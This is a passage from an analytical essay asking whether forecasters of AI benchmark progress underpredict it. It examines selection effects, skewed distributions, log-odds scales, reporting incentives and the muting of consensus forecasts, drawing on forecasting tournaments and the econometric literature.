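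Revising the tasks can have the same effect. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task suite. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). If METR switched versions after a forecast was made, a correct forecast of three doublings on the old version would look too low, because the measured rise on the new one would be about 3.6 doublings.

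### Why separate years weigh more

Underpredictions in different years are harder to reconcile with optimal forecasting than many underpredictions in one year. An optimal forecaster who has seen last year's errors takes them into account, so they can't help predict this year's. If the forecasts cover periods that don't overlap, the errors from one period are therefore uncorrelated with those from the next, even if all the benchmarks move together within each period. With a correlation of 0.5 within each year, eight errors from one year provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent errors, while four from each of two years provide as much as 3.2.

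The record contains four periods that barely overlap:

| Period | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2022 | Hypermind | Mean error of +11.6 points on four benchmarks |
| Mid-2022 to 2024 | Tournament participants | All three benchmark scores in the upper half of both groups' forecasts |
| Early 2025 to December 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Mean error of +6.55 points on four benchmarks |
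| Late 2025 to December 2026 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) at 33% or more, against a forecast of 14% |

The last period isn't over, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the sign of the error can no longer change.

If a shortfall and an overshoot were equally likely in each period, four shortfalls in a row would happen one time in 16. That is suggestive, and it doesn't depend on guessing how closely the benchmarks move together. For the reasons above, it may well be better evidence than a list of 20 missed forecasts, though it looks less impressive.

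But the run depends on which forecasts represent each period. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were about right on MATH and MMLU for June 2023. If their forecasts replaced those of the tournament's participants in the second period, there would be no clear run of four. The last period is also based on a single benchmark with 15 problems. The run is evidence against forecasters in general only if there is a reason to choose these groups other than that their forecasts were too low.

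### Which questions and misses get counted

Organisers usually look for benchmarks that are hard, fairly new and relevant to what AI companies are doing. All five benchmarks in the 2025 survey relate to AI research and development, and Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise their company's score on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on such benchmarks probably rise faster than on obscure ones.

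Respondents knew which benchmarks they were forecasting, so an optimal forecaster would have allowed for the attention those benchmarks were likely to get. This kind of selection therefore doesn't justify forecasts that were too low on average. It does limit how far we can generalize from the errors to AI as a whole, because forecasts for less popular tests might have been too high.

Selection is a more serious problem when the outcome determines whether a question counts. The tournament's Olympiad question was about the year AI would win a gold medal, so only a win could settle it in 2025. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates and would have counted whatever the results.

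Much of the statistical case depends on the Olympiad, the tournament's most famous miss and the one result that could have been counted only as a miss. Without it, the superforecasters' average tail probability rises from 9.7% to 12.2% and the experts' from 24.6% to 30.0%. By Fisher's method, still assuming independence, the chance of doing this badly rises from 0.008 to 0.04 for the superforecasters and from 0.13 to 0.28 for the experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the superforecasters' figure becomes 0.07 by the normal-curve method.

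Organisers also have to decide what to do when a question no longer fits the facts. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to cancel the survey's question about OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the company had changed its rating system. The question later resolved as Yes. That may well have been right, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard, according to Epoch AI. But if organisers are more willing to resolve such a question instead of cancelling it when something dramatic has happened, they will make forecasters look too cautious.

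Publicity is a stronger filter. Suppose a forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 points, and journalists report only the largest underprediction from each set of four. The largest of four such errors averages about 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so readers would see an average underprediction of about 12 points from an unbiased forecaster. They would tend to hear about results like Cybench's +20.

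Selective reading can suggest overprediction as easily as underprediction. A reader who followed only the AI Forecast Ledger, where most of the settled predictions failed, would conclude that people overpredict AI, and one who read only about the Olympiad would conclude that they underpredict it.

### Do errors on other technologies cancel the shortfall?

The tournament's participants overpredicted progress in climate technology. Someone defending them could argue that we should judge forecasters on all technologies together, because some will advance faster than expected and others more slowly, and it would be unfair to single out AI just because it was one of the faster ones.

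That defence fails because the tournament treated AI as a separate subject from the beginning, before any results were in. It did the same for climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and recruited experts in each subject. Every participant knew that the question about the MATH benchmark concerned AI and the one about the price of hydrogen didn't. An optimal forecaster would have used that knowledge, so its expected error has to be zero on the AI questions alone.

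Suppose a forecaster underpredicts AI progress by 10 points on average and overpredicts progress in climate technology by the same amount. The errors cancel in the total, but adding 10 points to every AI forecast and subtracting 10 from every climate one would make both sets more accurate. A forecaster who expects about the same moderate pace from every technology could have a mean error of zero and still miss useful information about each one.

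This reply is also limited, because a critic can nearly always find some category in which the forecasts did badly. If we test ten independent categories at the 5% level, an unbiased forecaster will fail at least one 40% of the time. AI is a less arbitrary choice than most, because people were already arguing about its pace. Even so, if one advance can move all the AI scores, the category may amount to only one or two independent observations between 2022 and 2024. An optimal forecaster, whose expected error is zero, will sometimes do badly on so few observations by chance.

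The same reasoning applies within AI, where the evidence is better. On Open Philanthropy's questions, the Metaculus crowd looked unbiased overall only because it underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted computing power and publications.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared the categories with a regression. Outcomes were higher relative to the forecasts for benchmarks than for each of the other three categories (p < 0.01 in each case). Correcting for three comparisons would still leave the p-values below 0.03. The regression presumably treats the questions as independent, so the true p-values are probably higher. But many questions in the other categories were also about AI and covered the same few years, so a general surge in AI would have tended to raise the number of AI papers as well as benchmark scores. Such a surge can't easily explain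 why forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for the number of papers.

Prieto notes that most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasters were therefore underpredicting benchmarks before the burst of progress that produced the best-known misses. They could have improved their record at the time by forecasting higher benchmark scores and lower figures for supercomputers and paper counts.

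## Do medians, benchmark scales or incentives lower the forecast?

A forecaster can know the right odds and still report a number that is too low on average, most simply by reporting the median. In the earlier example of a 20% chance of gaining 40 points and an 80% chance of gaining 5, the mean is 12 points but the median is only 5. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, 5 is the better forecast, with an expected penalty of 7 compared with 11.2 for a forecast of 12. Someone who forecasts 5 every year will be exactly right four years in five and 35 points too low in the other, so their forecasts will be 7 points too low on average.

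Whether 5 is a good answer depends on the question. Taggart argues that anyone who wants a single number should either announce the penalty in advance or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues specify the median for the headline forecasts. If panelists think outcomes could land further above their median than below it, outcomes should exceed the median on average.

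The gap between the mean and the median can be large. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price that was usually small and occasionally very large. A forecaster who knew the process perfectly and reported the mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of someone who said 0.05 every day. Reporting the median lowered the error to 0.86, but the median was 45.5% of the mean, so outcomes would average 2.2 times the forecast.

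### How far an honest median falls short

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is natural to assume that a forecaster's uncertainty about them is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the outcome follows a normal distribution. If the median is 24 hours, an outcome twice as long is then as likely as one half as long. Doubling adds 24 hours but halving removes only 12, which pulls the mean above the median. The size of the gap depends on s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

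mean/median = exp(s²/2).

If s is 0.5, the outcome falls within a factor of 1.65 of the median about two-thirds of the time, and the mean is 1.13 times the median. If s is 1, that factor is 2.7 and the mean is 1.65 times the median.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Those figures imply an s of about 0.58 and a mean of about 28 hours, so reporting the median instead of the mean lowered her forecast by about four hours. If the outcome is 40 hours, that difference explains only about a quarter of her 16-hour error.

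The LEAP experts' answers show how much the gap varies between questions. For global private investment in AI in 2030, the median expert's three percentiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A lognormal distribution with roughly those percentiles has a mean of about $314 billion, a fifth above the median. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%, which are almost symmetrical, so reporting the median should make little difference. (These are medians across experts, so they only roughly describe what any one expert believes.)

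### Do half the outcomes fall below the median?

A well-calibrated median forecast can be too low on average, but about half of outcomes should still fall below it, however skewed the distribution is. If skew explains the underprediction, we should see many small overpredictions and a few large underpredictions. If forecasters expect too little progress, more than half of outcomes will be above their medians.

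| Benchmark forecasts | Outcomes above the median | Outcomes below |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | 4 | 1 |

Ten of the 12 outcomes were above the median forecast. If the outcomes were independent, at least ten would land above honest medians about 2% of the time. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, and two of the 2025 outcomes, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were only just above the forecast. If both had been slightly lower, the count would have been eight of 12, and a count of at least eight would happen by chance 19% of the time.

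The tournament results include the superforecasters' probabilities as well as the direction of each miss. If the low probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published are tail probabilities, skew can't explain them, because they already reflect the whole distribution. A forecaster who expected a small gain but saw a real chance of a large one would have given the large one a higher probability.

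Prieto's percentiles for the Metaculus questions allow a fuller version of the same test, because outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of honest forecasts even if the distributions are skewed. Benchmark results instead tended to fall at high percentiles. The 95% confidence interval for their average percentile didn't overlap with the intervals for computing power or publications, and barely overlapped with the one for economic questions. Skew therefore doesn't explain why this crowd underpredicted benchmarks.

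Skew also affects how forecasts change over time. Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, notes that a good forecaster's revisions must average zero but needn't be equally likely to go up or down. Someone forecasting the value of a young start-up should usually revise it down a little, because most start-ups fail, and occasionally up a lot. A series of small revisions in one direction is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, and Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions instead. But this isn't much of a defence for AI forecasters who keep revising upwards, because if large jumps are possible but unlikely, most revisions to the expected score should be downwards.

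### Steady progress on a percentage scale

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The logistic curve is the standard example. If p is the share of problems a system solves, the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount each year.

Suppose the log-odds of a benchmark score rise by 2 a year, starting from a score of 5%. The score goes to 28%, then 74%, then 95%. The yearly gains are 23, 46 and 21 points, so the second year looks like a breakthrough even though progress was steady. Someone who expected another 23 points in the second year would be 23 points too low because they misread the curve. A forecaster who understands the curve would still be uncertain about how fast the log-odds will rise.

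In the table below, log-odds 2 lower than the median, equal to it and 2 higher are equally likely.

| Median | Slow outcome | Fast outcome | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 45.1% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 54.9% | 98.5% | 81.1% |

Near the bottom of a benchmark's scale, scores have much more room to land above the median than below it, so an honest median forecast will be too low on average, while near the top it will be too high. We should therefore expect forecasters who report medians to underpredict scores on new, very hard benchmarks and overpredict scores on ones that AI has nearly solved.

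The overprediction on SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. The median forecast of 88% left little room for a higher score, especially since Epoch AI thinks 5% to 10% of the problems are probably flawed. Some respondents had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, which led them to forecasts near the ceiling. A few others seem to have ignored the ceiling on RE-Bench, forecasting scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

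But the scale can't explain why forecasts in that survey were too low on average. Three of the four percentage forecasts had medians of 60% or more, where skew should make outcomes fall slightly below the median on average. The median was 62% on Cybench, where the miss was largest.

Measuring the errors in log-odds does make the shortfall look less impressive.

| Benchmark | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
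|---|---|---|
| Cybench | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath | +0.7 | +0.03 |
| Mean | +6.55 | +0.27 |

In log-odds, the overprediction on SWE-bench Verified almost cancels the underprediction on OSWorld, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds near 100%. The mean error is about 0.8 standard errors above zero in log-odds and 1.1 in percentage points, so neither is distinguishable from chance.

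Other misses are just as bad in log-odds. The Hypermind forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by 0.67 log-odds in their first year, from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose by 2.6. The percentage scale can also make a miss look too small. When LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath in 2025, the record was 19%, and their median for the end of 2030 was 75%. By September 2026 the record had reached 94%, 19 points above that median. In log-odds, the experts had expected a rise of about 2.5 in over five years, and the record rose by 4.2 in little more than one.

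Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. A gain of one log-odds on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, whereas a gain of one percentage point corresponded to 1.31 points. A forecaster who expected MMLU-Pro scores to rise as fast as MMLU scores had would therefore have been too low if they worked in percentage points, but about right if they worked in log-odds. Log-odds still aren't necessarily the right scale, because six systems are very few, the two tests differ in more than difficulty, and Costa notes that other scales for scores between 0% and 100% are also defensible.

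The choice of scale doesn't change how many outcomes fall above or below the median. An outcome above the median in points is also above it in log-odds, and at the same percentile. Prieto's result would be the same on any scale that keeps scores in the same order.

### The best of many systems

Most benchmark questions ask for the record, which is the highest score by any system. The expected record is therefore higher than the expected score of a typical leading system.

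Suppose ten systems' scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The best score will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 72%. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because developers use similar methods, that gap is half as large and the expected best score is about 66%. Extra attempts also raise the expected best score if developers can report their best attempt.

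The median gain in a record can also be below the mean gain, because the record stands if nobody beats it. For example, if next year's best new score is equally likely to be above or below today's record, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the median gain is zero but the mean gain is 4 points.

An optimal forecaster accounts for all of this, so it doesn't excuse a low forecast. Someone who pictures one typical future system and reports its likely score isn't forecasting the score of the best system. Reporting the median doesn't excuse a low forecast either, because the median score for the best of ten independent systems is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean for a single system, almost the same as the best system's average of 1.54.

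This kind of mistake may have contributed to the miss on Cybench. Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen explanations and found that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. But only one company has to report a high score to set a record. If each of five companies independently had a 70% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all five would do so is only 17%. If they all responded to the same public pressure, that chance would be higher and the respondents' argument stronger.

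A benchmark's record score can also understate what AI systems can do because few of them have been tested on it, as with RE-Bench in 2025. Forecasters who expected every leading developer to try the benchmark would have had good reason to predict a higher record than those who foresaw how little testing there would be.

### Reasons to shade a forecast

A forecaster may also report a lower number than they believe because being too high would hurt them more than being too low. Researchers may look credulous if they predict a breakthrough that doesn't come, whereas if they miss one, many others will have missed it too. Suppose the penalty for each point of overprediction is three times the penalty for each point of underprediction. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is then the 25th percentile. Raising it by a point would add 3 to the penalty with a probability of 25% and subtract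 1 with a probability of 75%, so the expected penalty would not fall. If the forecaster's uncertainty is normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 25th percentile is 6.7 points below the mean.

That is almost the same as the average shortfall in the 2025 survey, but the match is very weak evidence that forecasters shade their forecasts. A different ratio of penalties for predicting too high and too low would fit a different shortfall, and reversing the penalties would fit an overprediction. Counting the outcomes above and below the forecast doesn't help either. Three-quarters of outcomes should be above a forecast shaded in this way, but the same would happen if the forecaster had honestly expected too little progress. Showing that forecasters shade would require evidence about their incentives, or a comparison of the same people's public and private forecasts.

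In other fields, forecasters' incentives don't consistently push forecasts down. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) reviews studies of economic forecasts. Artis and Marcellino found biases in both directions in IMF and OECD forecasts of government deficits, while Dovern and Jannsen found that professional forecasters tend to overestimate economic growth. According to *Experts' earning forecasts*, financial analysts are too optimistic about company results on average, possibly because their employers benefit from rising share prices. AI company leaders have a similar reason to forecast high because they need to attract investors.

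The main AI forecasting projects give people some reason to be honest. LEAP pays experts about $167 a survey whatever they predict, and adds prizes for accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) explains that forecasters whose pay is their score under a proper scoring rule maximise their expected pay by reporting their true beliefs. Few forecasters outside laboratories are paid this way, and prizes for the best forecasters can distort their answers. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which the forecasters closest to the outcome win or share a prize. Forecasters in the model exaggerate how they differ from the general expectation, because they would share the prize with fewer people if they won. This would spread forecasts out in both directions but wouldn't obviously make them too low.

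Even a proper scoring rule can penalize an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) finds that, depending on the rule, forecasters can have an incentive to report distributions that are too wide, too narrow or shifted to one side. In data from a Covid-19 forecasting project and a forecasting competition, the logarithmic score generally penalized wide distributions less than a common alternative did. A distribution that is too wide would make surprising outcomes look less surprising, but the opposite happened to the superforecasters.

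The little evidence we have doesn't suggest that concern for reputation makes AI forecasters lower their predictions much. The 2025 survey had a public leaderboard where people could choose to show their names. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reports how three of its named staff did. Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, and all three had predicted too much progress. They are hardly typical, since people known for expecting fast progress may have more to lose by sounding cautious.

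The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded persuasive arguments in its 2022 tournament, which might have discouraged participants from giving numbers that others would find absurd. But the same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The Metaculus crowd, competing for prize money, overpredicted the number of AI papers but underpredicted benchmark scores. A general fear of looking credulous wouldn't produce that combination, but a fear of looking credulous about AI's abilities might.

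### When a forecast changes the outcome

*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that shading a forecast can be optimal even if errors in both directions are equally bad. In its model, a decision-maker reads the forecast and then tries to move the outcome towards a target. The forecaster doesn't know how strongly the decision-maker will react. A more extreme forecast provokes a larger reaction, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

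Suppose the outcome would be 60 if nobody intervened, and the target is 40. The decision-maker will lower the outcome by either 20% or 80% of the difference between the forecast and the target, with equal probability. An unbiased forecast would be 53.3, which would lead to an outcome of 57.3 or 49.3 and an expected squared error of 16. If the forecast were 52.8 instead, the outcome would average 53.6, so the forecast would be 0.8 too low on average. But the expected squared error would fall to 15.4, because the lower forecast prompts a smaller reaction, which leaves less uncertainty about the outcome.

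The decision-maker in this example takes the forecast at face value. If they understand how the forecaster adjusts it, the same uncertainty about the reaction gives an average error of 2 points, a tenth of the distance to the target. The bias disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how strong the reaction will be, or if the decision-maker ignores the forecast.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu had central banks in mind. The Federal Reserve's policymakers use their staff's inflation forecasts to set interest rates, which affect inflation. The staff's forecasts have been biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias has changed over the decades. Capistrán attributed these changes to shifts in whether the Fed considered it worse to overpredict or underpredict inflation. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu object that shifts in preferences can explain any pattern after the fact, unless someone specifies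 in advance what causes the shifts. The same objection applies to explaining low AI forecasts by a fear of looking credulous.

Their own model fits AI benchmarks poorly because it would need somebody who wants to keep the MATH record near a target, reads the forecasts, and slows progress by an unpredictable amount when the forecasts are high. It is hard to think of anyone who would do this, particularly in response to forecasts on a website with a few dozen participants. Feedback could matter more for forecasts of AI's risks or its effects on jobs, because a government might act on those. Forecasters would then move their forecasts towards the government's target, so the forecasts would be too low only when AI was on course to exceed it.

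## Does averaging many forecasters lower the forecast?

Most published AI forecasts are the mean or median of many people's answers. Taking the mean can't itself lower the forecast, because the mean equals the average participant's forecast. But the mean can stay too close to the estimate they all started from, even if each participant reasons perfectly from the evidence they have.

Suppose a large group of forecasters share a prior, which is what they would predict without any new evidence. They expect a benchmark's top score to rise by 30 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Each then sees a private clue, equal to the true rise plus random noise that also has a standard deviation of 10. The best forecast moves from the prior towards the clue by a fraction

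k = Var(outcome)/(Var(outcome) + Var(noise)) = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5.

Someone whose clue is 50 should therefore forecast 40. If the true rise is 50 points, the clues average 50, because the noise cancels out across the group. But each person moves only halfway from 30 to their own clue, so the forecasts average 40. That consensus is 10 points too low, even though the group's combined evidence pointed to 50.

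No individual forecaster has made a mistake. A forecaster whose clue is 20 points above the prior can't tell how much of that gap is noise, but on average half of it is, so they forecast 10 points above the prior. Outcomes then average 10 points above the prior too, so the forecaster passes the Mincer-Zarnowitz test with a slope of 1. Averaging many forecasts removes the noise, but each forecaster has already halved their clue's distance from the prior to allow for it. When the consensus is 10 points above the prior, the outcome is therefore 20 points above it, and the slope is 2.

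The consensus is still more accurate than its members, with an expected squared error of 25 compared with 50 for an individual. Doubling its distance from the prior would eliminate that error. In a group of ten, averaging leaves some noise, so the best multiplier for that distance is about 1.8, which cuts the expected squared error from 27.5 to 9.1. The same kind of adjustment would make an optimal individual forecast worse, but it improves the consensus because averaging the forecasts gives too little weight to the group's combined evidence.

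Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a general version of this result. A forecast that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as the most variable individual forecast, whereas a weighted average never varies more than that. In the example, individual forecasts have a variance of 50 and the consensus has a variance of 25, but a forecast that used all the clues would have a variance of 100. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, shows that practically any average that always falls between the lowest and highest forecasts has the same defect, so switching to the median doesn't help.

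### Comparing errors with revisions

Researchers can rarely observe forecasters' priors or private clues, but they can observe how forecasts change. In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed a regression that uses those changes:

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision.

If b is positive, the forecast tends to remain too low after upward revisions and too high after downward ones. In the example, the consensus moves by k times the distance from the prior to the outcome, leaving an error of (1 − k) times that distance. So b is (1 − k)/k, which is 1 when k is 0.5. For an individual optimal forecaster, b is zero, because their error is unrelated to anything they know, including their own last revision.

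Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at about 1.2 for consensus forecasts of US inflation, according to *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020). If private noise were the only cause, each forecaster would move about 45% of the way towards their evidence. But a positive b for the consensus could also mean that individuals revise too little, so researchers need to test individual forecasts too.

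Bordalo and colleagues estimated b for 22 series of forecasts from two surveys of professional forecasters, including forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates. For the consensus, b was positive in 17 series, and significantly so in nine at the 5% level, which means the consensus forecast mostly moved too little. Individual forecasters mostly revised too much, with b negative in 14 series and significantly so in eight.

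Both can happen at once because people who overreact to their own clue still don't react to other people's clues. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the example, that would raise the weight on each clue from 0.5 to 0.75. The consensus would then move 15 of the 20 points, and b would be +0.33 for the consensus but −0.33 for individuals.

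Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found the same contrast in US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020, with b at 1.12 for the average forecast and −0.20 for individuals. They think forecasters are overconfident about their own information. Forecasters overreacted to the previous consensus but underreacted to changes in unemployment and the exchange rate, so a general tendency to overreact doesn't explain all of the results. The economist Jeff Fuhrer, using partly the same survey, found instead that individuals significantly underreact to new information. The evidence that the consensus moves too slowly is stronger than the evidence on whether individuals overreact or underreact.

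A forecaster can fail the test without having poor judgement. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) applied it to machine-learning forecasts of company earnings. The forecasts for two years ahead overreacted strongly, yet over the whole period from 1986 to 2019 the machine-learning methods had a mean squared error 7% lower than human analysts'. These methods shrink their estimates towards zero by design, which biases the estimates but often makes them more accurate when data are limited and noisy. Increasing the shrinkage raised b, which would normally suggest a more sluggish forecaster.

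Their theoretical argument is less general than it may seem, because the forecaster in their model uses only the latest signal, which is enough to fail the test even without shrinkage. A forecaster who knew the odds and used every signal would pass. But real forecasters must estimate the odds from limited data, so a nonzero b for individuals is weak evidence of a psychological bias.

### Extremizing

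When the forecasts are probabilities, the usual correction is to extremize the pooled figure, which means pushing it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää gives the example of two doctors who each think a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy, one having seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Any average of their forecasts is 90%, but someone who saw both results should usually be more confident than that.

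The right answer depends on the prior. Suppose the two tests' errors are independent. If half of such patients are healthy, each doctor's result multiplies the odds by nine, and together they raise the chance that the patient is healthy to 98.8%. If 80% are healthy, the combined chance is 95%. If 95% are healthy, each result slightly lowers the chance, and together they lower it to 81%.

We should therefore push the forecast away from the prior, which may mean moving it towards 50%. Satopää and Ungar consider a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters' evidence suggests that rain is more likely than usual, so pushing the forecast towards zero would be a mistake.

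Averaging can distort probabilities even when forecasters have no private evidence. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. Someone who should say 98% can be 20 points too low but only two points too high.

Extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events in a study by Mellers and colleagues, cited by Satopää et al. (2014). It is harder to decide how far to extremize, because that depends on how much information the forecasters share. The table below shows the earlier example for a very large group, but with part of the noise common to everyone, as could happen if they all relied on the same misleading test result.

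| Share of noise in common | Best multiplier | Squared error, plain average | Squared error, best multiplier | Squared error, distance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1.33 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 50 |
| All | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If all the forecasters see exactly the same evidence, their average is already the best forecast, and doubling its distance from the prior doubles the expected squared error. If they also overreact to that evidence, the average should move back towards the prior. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing.

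A safer approach is to estimate the adjustment from earlier questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this kind of recalibration improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Recalibration can make forecasts more or less extreme, so the improvement doesn't show that the bots were too cautious.

The usual extremizing rule would have made the best-known AI miss worse. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and doubling the log-odds lowers that to about 0.06%. Extremizing away from their prior would have helped only if that prior had been below 2.3%. With a prior of 1%, for example, doubling the forecast's distance from the prior in log-odds would have raised the forecast to about 5%.

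### Muted in both directions

If the true rise in the first example is 10 points instead of 50, the consensus will be 20, which is 10 points too high. When the shared prior is right on average, such errors cancel out, and combining the forecasts doesn't make the consensus too low on average. If the prior is 10 points too low on average, the consensus will be 5 points too low on average, but so will the individual forecasts, because the shortfall comes from the prior.

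Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression separates slow revision, which affects the slope, b, from an average shortfall unrelated to revisions, which shows up in the intercept, a. In the inflation forecasts that Broer and Kohlhas studied, the consensus had a large slope, but its intercept was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds, b was −0.02 in one of the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, so the consensus showed no sign of revising too slowly, but the forecasts were on average half a percentage point too high. Rates fell over most of the period, and forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend.

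Over a short period, a consensus forecast that revises slowly can still look like one that is too low on average, because it will be too low in every year that AI progress is faster than a sound prior implied.

### Disagreement on the expert panel

LEAP's headline forecasts are medians across its panelists, so they could be muted in this way. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts.

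That is more disagreement than private evidence alone should produce. In the first example, each forecaster's remaining uncertainty has a variance of (1 − k) × 100 = 50. The variance between forecasts is k(1 − k) × 100 = 25, so disagreement makes up a third of the total variance. The ratio of disagreement to uncertainty is k, which can't exceed 1, so disagreement can't average more than half of the total. The same limit applies to any large group that shares a prior and uses its evidence correctly, even if some of the evidence overlaps.

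The panel's 51% is just above this ceiling. The excess is too small to mean much, especially since Murphy and colleagues had to make assumptions to turn a few percentiles into full distributions. But even a figure near 50% would require a k near 1, which would mean that each expert's evidence almost settled the question and there was hardly any muting to correct. The experts' wide ranges suggest their evidence is much weaker than that, so some of the disagreement must have another source, such as different priors, overconfidence or careless answers.

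If forecasters disagreed only because their priors differed, there would be no reason to extremize the consensus. Suppose one expert expects a rise of 20 points and another expects 40, and both then see a public clue pointing to 50. With k at 0.5, they forecast 35 and 45. Their average of 40 is what someone with a prior of 30 would forecast from that clue, so there is no unused evidence for extremizing to recover.

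Some of the panel's answers are easier to explain this way. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Most of the relevant evidence was public. Company staff may have seen unreleased models, but Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences among the forecasts of people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. If inside knowledge caused much of the disagreement, we would expect company staff's forecasts to differ more from everyone else's.

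We can't tell from the panel's misses whether muting caused them. Most panelists were far too low on FrontierMath, but that doesn't rule out a problem with averaging, because in the first example about 98% of individual forecasts are also too low when the outcome is 20 points above the prior. But a prior that was too low would produce much the same pattern.

### What a proper test would need

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the same people to forecast the same outcome at least twice before it is known. They could then run the regression on each person's forecasts and on the consensus. If b were positive for the consensus but near zero for individuals, private evidence would be the likely cause. If it were positive for both, individuals would probably be revising too little. A positive intercept would suggest that forecasts were too low on average.

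LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 provides the panel's first such forecasts, from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their expected impact by more than one point on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than one. They evidently noticed different news or interpreted it differently, but nobody can calculate their errors until 2040. A third round would at least let researchers check whether upward revisions of the consensus tend to follow earlier upward revisions, which would suggest that the consensus moves too slowly.

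In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters revised their MATH forecast upward by too little, while the domain experts revised their forecast of training costs in the wrong direction. These revisions don't settle the question, because they erred in different ways and two cases are too few to estimate a reliable slope. A useful test would need repeated forecasts of many questions over several separate years, with a record of what the forecasters had seen each time, including whether they could see one another's forecasts. Forecasters who can see them will have less private evidence that an average would leave out.

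## Can a rational forecaster err in the same direction for years?

An optimal forecaster's errors average zero across all the futures that were possible when they made their forecasts, but only one of those futures happens. If AI progresses unusually fast, the forecasts may be too low year after year. The slower futures, in which the same forecasts would have been too high, never appear in the record.

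Suppose some measure of AI capability grows at a fixed underlying rate, plus yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. A forecaster who doesn't know the rate starts with a prior of 1 doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true rate is 2. The prior is as uncertain as one year's growth figure, so Bayes' rule gives it the same weight as one year of data. If growth averages 2, the forecast is 1 in the first year, (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 in the second, (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67 in the third and 1.75 in the fourth. The expected shortfalls are therefore 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 doublings.

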